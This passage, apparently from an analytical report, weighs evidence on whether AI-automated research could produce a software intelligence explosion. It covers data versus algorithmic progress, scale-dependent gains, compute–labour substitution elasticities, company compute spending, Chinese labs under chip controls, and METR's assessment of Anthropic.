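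The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already offered an explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same design and training set-up as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all the difference to training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and model answers, and they build copies of popular websites in which AI agents can practise. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such material, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

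Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed, to see which change matters more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports an experiment of this kind. The team took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest compute budget, 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined reduction.

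The article describes the gains from data and recipe as mostly independent, which is truer of test scores than of compute. Together, the newest data and recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year. If the two savings were independent, they would multiply to a factor of about 44.

This is a direct test because the experimenters controlled compute, but the models were tiny. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 50 million times as much training compute as the largest of them. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering probably helps it more than a large one. Many changes in model design also help keep very large training runs from failing, and a small run can't show that benefit. On the other hand, the experiment left out artificially generated data and material written by experts, on which companies now spend heavily. The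 results therefore support Millidge's claim for small-scale pretraining but don't settle the split at the frontier.

If software progress comes mainly from better data, parts of AI research may be easier to automate than the term "algorithmic progress" suggests. Researchers can often improve a dataset by changing the filter, training a small model and checking its scores. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out that automated researchers could run such tests. Ho adds that gains from data may depend less on ever-larger training runs, so AI systems that built better practice tasks for their successors might sustain an intelligence explosion on existing chips.

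Millidge draws nearly the opposite lesson. Millidge takes the need to pay experts to cover one skill after another as a sign that current systems lack something essential in how they learn, and that this route will be slow and expensive. The speed depends heavily on the kind of data. AI can generate and check its own exercises in programming and mathematics as fast as its chips allow, but learning how patients respond to a treatment means waiting for them to respond. The gains from filtering also run out eventually, because the stock of human writing is finite. A model that learns mainly by imitating a larger one is cheaper than the larger one but not necessarily better.

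The data argument also affects estimates of r, the returns to research effort, because they usually leave out the experts who write training material. If spending on those experts grew faster than the number of researchers, total effort grew faster than estimated, and the true r is lower.

### Why past shares do not predict what happens if one source stops

Researchers use compute to find and test better software, so software does not improve independently of compute. If compute has supplied 58% of progress and then stops growing, progress will not necessarily continue at 42% of its former pace.

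Whitfill and colleagues model an extreme case in which software progress depends only on the compute available for experiments. If growth in all compute halves, software progress and growth in the time horizon eventually halve too. Applying the 58% share directly would give a fall of only 29%. Adding human researchers to the model reduces the fall from 50% to about 45%. They also apply the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, four years later than if the past trend continued.

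Gains from compute also depended on software. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, better model designs helped mainly by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which made larger amounts of compute usable. The accounting credits compute with growth that those designs made possible. If software had stopped improving in 2020, much of the later increase in compute might have achieved little.

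Past shares also do not limit what software could do alone. They come from years in which people did nearly all the research, and millions of AI systems doing research might improve software much faster than people did. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming, in their main model, that labour does not limit progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats whether software could take off with total compute held constant as a separate question from the more tractable ones that existing data can answer. The record since 2010 cannot settle whether it could, because the number of researchers and their compute grew together.

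## Experiments on which algorithmic gains need large scale

Compute and ideas have historically grown together. Researchers can separate their effects by training models with an old method and a new one on the same amount of compute, then repeating the comparison with more compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. They concluded that most of the gain probably came from two innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

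### Taking a small model apart

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler version, retuned the size of the learning steps, and measured how much compute each model needed to predict web text equally well.

| What the component does | Older or simpler version | Modern version | Efficiency gain |
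|---|---|---|---|
| Rescales signals inside the network | after each layer | before each layer | 1.87× |
| Adjusts the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Keeps track of word order | sinusoidal encoding | rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| Transforms signals within a layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Changes the learning rate during training | various schedules | cosine schedule | under 1.05× |

None of these changes halves the compute needed, and their gains overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four changes predicted a 3.55-fold loss in efficiency if all four were reversed at once, but the fitted curves showed only a 1.33-fold loss, and individual training runs showed a 2.7-fold loss. The paper compares reversing a change to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

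The older networks in the comparison were LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time and were standard before the transformer. At this small scale, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. Published estimates give further factors of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Together these factors multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

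### How the transformer's advantage grows

To look for the missing factor, the team trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs over a similar range. For each type they fitted a curve relating prediction error L to training compute C:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A larger α means that error falls faster as compute grows. α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for 2017-style transformers and 0.093 for modern ones, so most of the increase came from the switch to transformers, and later improvements hardly changed it. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold. Forethought puts it at about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17.

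The other scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, put most of any extra compute into a larger model, while the later Chinchilla rule put more into data. Gundlach and colleagues used published equations, not an experiment, to calculate the benefit of switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule. They found a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18-fold at 10^24. It is unclear how many developers had followed the Kaplan rule.

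At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the budget they use for 2023, the estimated gains since the LSTM are

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

With unrounded inputs the total is 3,360. The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

Over the eleven years from 2012, this is a gain of 2.1-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold a year for the 76-fold gain at small scale. But only the small-scale total includes better data and tokens. Adding the same allowance for them to the large-scale total raises it to about 16,000-fold, or 2.4-fold a year, which closes most of the gap with Ho and colleagues' estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper's rates as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier.

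The large-scale rate is much less certain than the small-scale one. The LSTM experiments stopped at about 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure extends the curve by a factor of 100,000. If the gap between the slopes were 25% narrower or wider, and the curves still matched the results at 10^16, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers but little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The 1.3 × 10^22 figure is the trend for notable models, and the largest models use far more computing power. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is more than a thousand times higher.

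When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, because the paper assumes that mixture-of-experts designs save the same fraction of compute at every scale. Measured algorithmic efficiency can therefore rise steadily for years without any new inventions.

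### Sorting innovations by the compute they need

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked which innovations would still help a developer with limited compute. They compared each method with its predecessor at low and high compute. They called a method compute-independent if the gain was similar at both, and compute-dependent if the gain was small or negative at low compute but large at high compute.

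Sanderson and colleagues made this classification mainly from published results. They counted the transformer as compute-dependent partly because an earlier study of speech models found LSTMs more efficient at small sizes, though on text Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer well ahead even at 10^15 operations. To estimate the size of the transformer's gain, Sanderson and colleagues used the original translation tests. For English to French, the best competing model needed 7.7 × 10^19 operations, while a transformer at least as good needed 3.3 × 10^18, or 23 times fewer. A similar comparison with a group of models gave a factor of about 50.

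They then tested five methods on scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each model for 50,000 steps. A method's score is 50,000 divided by the number of steps it needed to match the unmodified model's final error, so a method that needed 25,000 steps scores 2. Methods that never matched that error were compared with the unmodified model at their own best error, which gave them a score below 1.

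| Method | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent methods together | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent methods did harm in the smaller model and only slight harm in the larger one. This fits the classification, but neither method produced a gain at either size. The compute-independent methods fit it less well, because their combined benefit nearly halved in the larger model. The unmodified larger model took less than five times as long to train as the smaller one, so the experiment covers a very narrow range of scale. The team did not compare the transformer with its predecessors or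 test mixture-of-experts designs, which have the largest estimated gains.

The score also leaves out savings that would matter on a fixed stock of chips. FlashAttention reorganises calculations to spend less time moving data. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but scored exactly 1 because it doesn't reduce the number of operations. Multi-query attention barely affects training, but in its original test it made text generation 12 times as fast. A company running AI researchers could use that gain to run more of them on the same chips.

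Josephson (2025), one of the study's researchers, estimated in a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains were compute-dependent. The post doesn't show how to reach that figure. Multiplying the study's estimates and comparing them on a logarithmic scale gives 86–89%, close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the transformer dominates both calculations.

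### What happens when compute stops growing

A toy model shows how scale-dependence could stop a software intelligence explosion:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is whichever is smaller. The numbers below are arbitrary.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
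| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 200 | 40,000 |

Doubling algorithm quality, A, from 20 to 40 doubles ability. Once A reaches 100, better algorithms add nothing, so an automated workforce that raised A to 500 would not increase ability further until more compute arrived. If compute, T, then doubles, ability rises fourfold. An analyst who expected twice the compute to give twice the ability would attribute the other factor of two to new algorithms, although A had not changed.

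Cunningham and colleagues note that scale-dependence would also weaken their estimate of the feedback loop, because the estimate assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does. In the toy model, that assumption fails completely once A passes T.

Real algorithms would stop helping at different points, and nobody knows whether the points for today's algorithms are closer to 20 or to 100. T can also rise somewhat without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The company could in principle have made those runs up to ten times as large, but only by giving up its experiments.

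### Can small experiments find large-scale gains?

Even if the largest gains appear only at scale, researchers may not need large experiments to find them. They can train a series of small models, fit a curve and extrapolate. According to Josephson, Tom Davidson makes this argument and adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the number of frontier-scale runs has fallen. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains.

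*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives some support to Davidson. It estimates that developing the transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations, about 500,000 times fewer than training GPT-4, and that FlashAttention took 6 × 10^20. At least one later change, an adjustment to rotary encoding for the Llama models, took 10^22. These estimates cover successful ideas and may leave out much of the computing power used to test ideas that failed. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

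Gundlach and colleagues' result is awkward for both sides of this dispute. They detected the transformer's steeper slope in three days on eight old graphics chips. If that slope holds across another factor of 100,000 in compute, automated researchers could look for steeper slopes with similarly small experiments. If such extrapolations are unreliable, large experiments matter more, but the evidence that the transformer's gain reached 352-fold is also weaker. Methods that do harm at small scale are harder to find this way, because a researcher might discard them before fitting any curve.

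### Gains the experiments did not test

Both studies cover only the main training run. Much of the recent improvement has come after that run, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Forethought expects this method to depend on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, and small models stop improving earlier. But no study has measured how the method's efficiency gain changes with compute.

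Neither team tested changes to training data, and gains from data may depend less on scale. Some data methods may even work less well at scale. Forethought cites research in which filtering out poor text helped at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter.

The sample of innovations is also small. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain Gundlach and colleagues measure, on a logarithmic scale, so their main finding depends heavily on one innovation. They also treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold, whereas Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7- to 11-fold and call it compute-dependent. Forethought cites two other studies in which this gain keeps rising with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. Replacing the constant with a gain that rises with compute would make the historical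 gains look even more dependent on scale.

### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

The experiments can indicate how much past progress would have been lost if compute had not grown. Forethought reports that the paper projects a 21,400-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10^18 operations. At fixed compute, efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the smaller gain comes from the switch to the transformer, so progress at fixed compute since that switch has been much slower than the 13-month average.

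If rising compute caused about half of measured software progress, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models would drop from 1.89 to about 0.95, just below the threshold for accelerating progress. But their estimate assumes that software improves about threefold a year. At the tenfold rate that Anson Ho now thinks more likely, that lower r would roughly double. In the Epoch AI post, Ho says he thinks the evidence on scale makes a software intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

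The experiments cannot show what millions of AI researchers would find with today's amount of compute. They retest ideas that people found while compute was growing, when researchers had good reason to pursue methods that would benefit from larger compute budgets. Researchers who expected no more compute would search differently. Sanderson and colleagues expect automated search to be especially good at finding compute-independent improvements, because each test takes little compute and many can run in parallel.

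A software intelligence explosion would also start from far more compute than 10^18 operations. Forethought suggests that each new scale makes new kinds of improvement possible, so many improvements might remain to be found even if the stock of chips stayed fixed. There could also be fewer than at earlier scales. Extrapolating from models of 29 million parameters cannot show how many there are, because nobody has tried these methods yet.

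## Whether more research effort can replace computing power

AI research is experimental. An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until somebody has trained models with it, and training takes chips. The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is therefore that, with a fixed stock of chips, additional researchers, however clever, would at some point only lengthen the queue to use them. Researchers can learn more from the same amount of compute by planning experiments more carefully, stopping failing ones early and testing on smaller models. How much more they can learn depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the compute that experiments use.

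### The production function

Economists usually describe such a trade-off with a formula that keeps the elasticity constant:

Y = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and Y is the research effort that K and L produce together. γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity. If we ignore crowding, the pace of progress is proportional to Y. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

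Suppose all three quantities start at 1, compute and labour have equal weight, and AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2

At an elasticity of 1, Y is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. At 2, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

| Elasticity | Y with 1,000 times the labour | Y with unlimited labour |
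|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 (10/11) | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the pace, but the ceiling may be as low as 2 or above 1,000. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, the ceiling at an elasticity of 5/6 drops from 32 to less than 8.

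*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, works out how the elasticity affects whether a software intelligence explosion can happen once AI does all the research. When the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition applies, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. When the elasticity is exactly 1, r × (1−γ) has to be above 1. If compute and research effort have equal weights, that requires an r above 2, and Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, 1.89 for language models, is slightly below that. When the elasticity is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

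### What four companies' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what companies bought as prices changed. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, a company will buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. For a company that minimises its costs, the formula implies

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

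With an elasticity of 2, for instance, companies would use four times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If that estimate is right, compute would hardly be a bottleneck.

They then changed one assumption. Perhaps what researchers need is experiments close in size to the largest models, which get more expensive as those models grow. The number of such experiments a company can run is

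E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest model, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

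Both answers come from the same data on company spending. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies put a growing share of their spending into it. If the input to research is raw compute, companies shifted towards the input that had become cheaper, as expected if compute and researchers are substitutes. But the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. If the input is near-frontier experiments, companies spent a growing share on the input whose relative price was rising, which suggests that they could not replace those experiments with more researchers.

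The data cannot show which version is right. Nobody outside the companies has a yearly record of research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes E constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version accounts for 98% of the variation. The staff figures include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

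The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have moved the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. The first estimate also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 2.58 and 0.89 fall on opposite sides of the threshold that their theory treats as decisive. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

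### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Sceptics have instead borrowed estimates from other industries. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which would limit AI progress to five or six times its present pace even with unlimited researchers. Tom Davidson responds to this argument in a research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which, with equal weights on labour and capital, imply ceilings between roughly 2 and 100 times the present pace.

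Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. Davidson argues that superintelligent researchers could think of much better ideas, design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running experiments at smaller scale. From these ceilings, Davidson estimates that the elasticity for AI research is between 0.83 and 1, assuming equal weights for compute and research effort. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, a ceiling of 30 requires an elasticity of about 0.89. The ceiling is Davidson's judgement, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic can reject it.

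The case against borrowing the manufacturing figures is stronger. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. The data also include the number of workers but not how clever or fast they are. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was sixfold.

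Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses eventually redesign production around whatever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could make such changes in days or weeks. But a new way of doing AI research would need testing on the same chips. Davidson's most extreme example, in which AI systems replace an experiment by doing its arithmetic themselves, saves no computing power because those systems also run on chips.

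A better argument is that experiments need less computing power as software improves. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If better software also doubles its AI workforce, both inputs have doubled, so neither is fixed and acceleration again requires an r above 1, whatever the elasticity. A sceptic can answer that researchers need experiments near the scale of the largest models, and that more efficient software makes those models more capable without changing how many such experiments the chips can run. Chan and colleagues note that this is why efficiency gains do not remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's analysis.

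Davidson has two answers. One is that AI researchers might learn from ever smaller experiments, which means a rising x in Whitfill and Wu's formula. A thousandfold increase in x would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments, but this gain would happen only once. To sustain an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips, extrapolation from small experiments would have to keep improving as the models grew more capable. The gains that appear only at large scale are a reason to doubt that it could.

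Davidson also answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, leaving room for fewer near-frontier experiments. But each leading company may still be running as many of these experiments as before. A reader of the note pointed out that a developer that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size, by spending another $50 million. Davidson suspects that training runs have also grown faster than companies' own compute, but is not confident.

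Other readers thought Davidson had conceded too much. The production function is symmetric, so if scarce compute limits what extra labour can do, scarce labour must equally limit what extra compute can do. In 13 years, the compute available for experiments grew perhaps 100-million-fold, and research labour 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, companies should by now have far more chips than their researchers can use, and should be spending a shrinking share of their money on chips. The opposite has happened. This is strong evidence against a low elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute, but much weaker evidence against a low elasticity between labour and near-frontier experiments, because companies have to buy more chips every year just to run the same number of those experiments.

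Suppose a company had all of OpenAI's chips, but its researchers thought ten times more slowly. If this company would progress far more slowly than OpenAI, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefit of faster thinking to run out at exactly human speed. The sceptic's best reply is that human researchers already think fast enough to make compute scarce, since OpenAI's researchers keep asking for more, whereas the slow company would have more than it could use.

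Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, and expects that compute would probably not hold back the early stages much. That expectation is optimistic. With 1,000 times the labour and the same compute, research speeds up 32-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, but only tenfold if it is 5/6. Even a tenfold speed-up is hardly reassuring for a government, because a high ceiling would limit how far an intelligence explosion went without giving a legislature time to respond to its start.

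### How companies divide their compute

Companies know better than anyone else what experiments are worth, and they spend heavily on them. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI used its compute in 2024 from press reports of documents shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research compute, whose cost was spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in total. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million.

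The other 90%, $4.5 billion, paid for experiments, but also for artificially generated training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Still, that sum would buy 900 near-frontier experiments if each cost 1% as much as all the year's final runs together.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used these figures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to check whether OpenAI was unusual.

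| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends on a very uncertain estimate for one video model, and the share drops to about 12% without the company's video models. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, which is what these figures measure. Outsiders know less about the biggest spenders. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its research and development compute to cost about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on training that year at $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of roughly $9.7 billion, but the training figure does not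 separate final runs from the rest.

These shares are evidence about the weights in the production function. According to Cunningham and colleagues, if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company adds 1% more of that input. Heavy spending on experiments therefore suggests a large weight on compute, which lowers the ceiling if there is one. But a single year's shares provide no evidence about the elasticity. Estimating it requires data on how the shares change when one input becomes far more plentiful than the other.

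Something like that may now be happening. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. AI systems that do research use the same chips as their experiments, so the company has to divide chips between them. If it published how it did so over several years, outsiders could estimate the elasticity much better than they can from headcounts and rental prices.

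### Experiments that could measure the elasticity

Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that would test this more directly by giving groups randomly chosen compute budgets. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well as the others, that would suggest compute is a weak constraint. They also want tests of how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, which would show whether x in Whitfill and Wu's formula is large. They are cautious about these proposals, since only a few companies could run the second kind of test at full scale.

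Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both labour and compute. Because human researchers are expensive, they also list cheaper alternatives. A company could use AI agents as the labour or, more cheaply still, ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably not reveal much about the elasticity, because a doubling is too small a change. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 46% at 2, and no manager could tell these apart. If labour rises 100-fold, research effort rises about 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold at the same three elasticities, differences that even a crude experiment could detect. AI agents make such a test possible, because a company can run 100 times as many of them for a week but cannot hire 100 times as many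 people.

### Forecasts for slower compute growth

If compute is the bottleneck, slower growth in compute should slow AI progress too. Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of time horizons on this assumption. They forecast a four-year delay before AI can do month-long tasks half the time, and a seven-year delay before it can do them 80% of the time. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because AI would reach them later, after OpenAI's planned growth in compute has slowed.

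The forecast multiplies future compute growth by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth. To check whether this ratio is stable, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute but levelled off slightly for the largest models. When they allowed for this slight levelling off, the forecast delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

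Recent data do not fit the premise well. The forecast assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months while compute keeps growing at its historical rate, but METR has measured a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. If the two growth rates were strictly proportional, compute would have had to grow about 1.6 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 puts growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year, no faster than before. Spending is an imperfect measure, since each dollar buys more compute every year, but something other than compute seems to have contributed to the acceleration. The forecast also assumes that labour does not limit progress, so the delays it predicts are not evidence against a software intelligence explosion.

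### Chinese companies under US chip controls

Chinese AI companies come closest to a natural experiment, because US export controls restrict the chips they can buy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet Chinese models have stayed fairly close behind. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 approached OpenAI's o1 on some tests with about a tenth of the training compute, although the compute figure for o1 is largely a guess. According to Epoch AI, the best openly released model on a group of computer-security tests in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which performed as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

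If effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold a year, a company six months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute. If that company has a tenth of the leader's chips, it has made up a factor of about three in some other way. If better research had supplied that factor, it would be good evidence that research effort can replace chips.

Much of the missing factor probably came from the leading companies. Epoch AI considers three ways a company short of chips could catch up: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, or training its models on the outputs of stronger ones. Epoch AI thinks the third, distillation, could save several-fold in compute, which is about the size of the missing factor. The distilled model in effect benefits from the compute used to train the stronger one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges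 with Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that these may have supplied 100 billion tokens of training data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models.

Copying also reduces the number of experiments a company needs, because the leader has already found out what works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, and several companies had their own within months. The Chinese record is therefore a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion, in which the company with the most advanced AI would have nobody to copy. Even followers still need experiments, since both MiniMax and Z.ai used most of their research compute for something other than final training runs.

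There are other reasons for caution. Outsiders don't know how much compute these companies have, because some of it comes from rented or smuggled chips. Distilled models may do better on popular tests than in ordinary use. The companies also differ in talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Companies rich in compute produced the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, but they could also afford more of the best researchers, so compute may not fully explain those advances.

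A shortage of compute may also push researchers towards methods that use less of it. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute can overtake the leaders, and thinks the gap in chips could widen over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing.

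### Limits on new capacity

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. At that rate, an intelligence explosion that lasted a year would end with two to three times as much computing capacity as it started with, even if nobody reacted to it. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, at 4.6-fold. If that continues, AI labour will become more plentiful relative to compute for experiments, which is when the elasticity matters most.

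The leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year. A company that held 10% of the world's AI computing power and grew fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.5-fold, would own all of it within five years. Epoch AI points out that well before then, the company's growth would depend on how fast the industry can produce chips. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production would require dramatic changes in the economy.

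Spending more money cannot quickly remove the physical limits either. A data centre needs processors, memory and a connection to the electricity grid, and a shortage of any one leaves the others idle. If chips suddenly became ten times as valuable to an AI company, it could outbid other buyers for existing chips and those already on order, but a new factory would take years to produce any. So for at least the first year, faster progress would have to come from better software, planned chip deliveries, and chips reassigned from serving customers.

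## What AI companies' own records and tests show

AI companies have the most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research, but they publish only part of it. In August 2026 Anthropic gave staff from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR thought AI was the main reason.

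### How METR measured the pace at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

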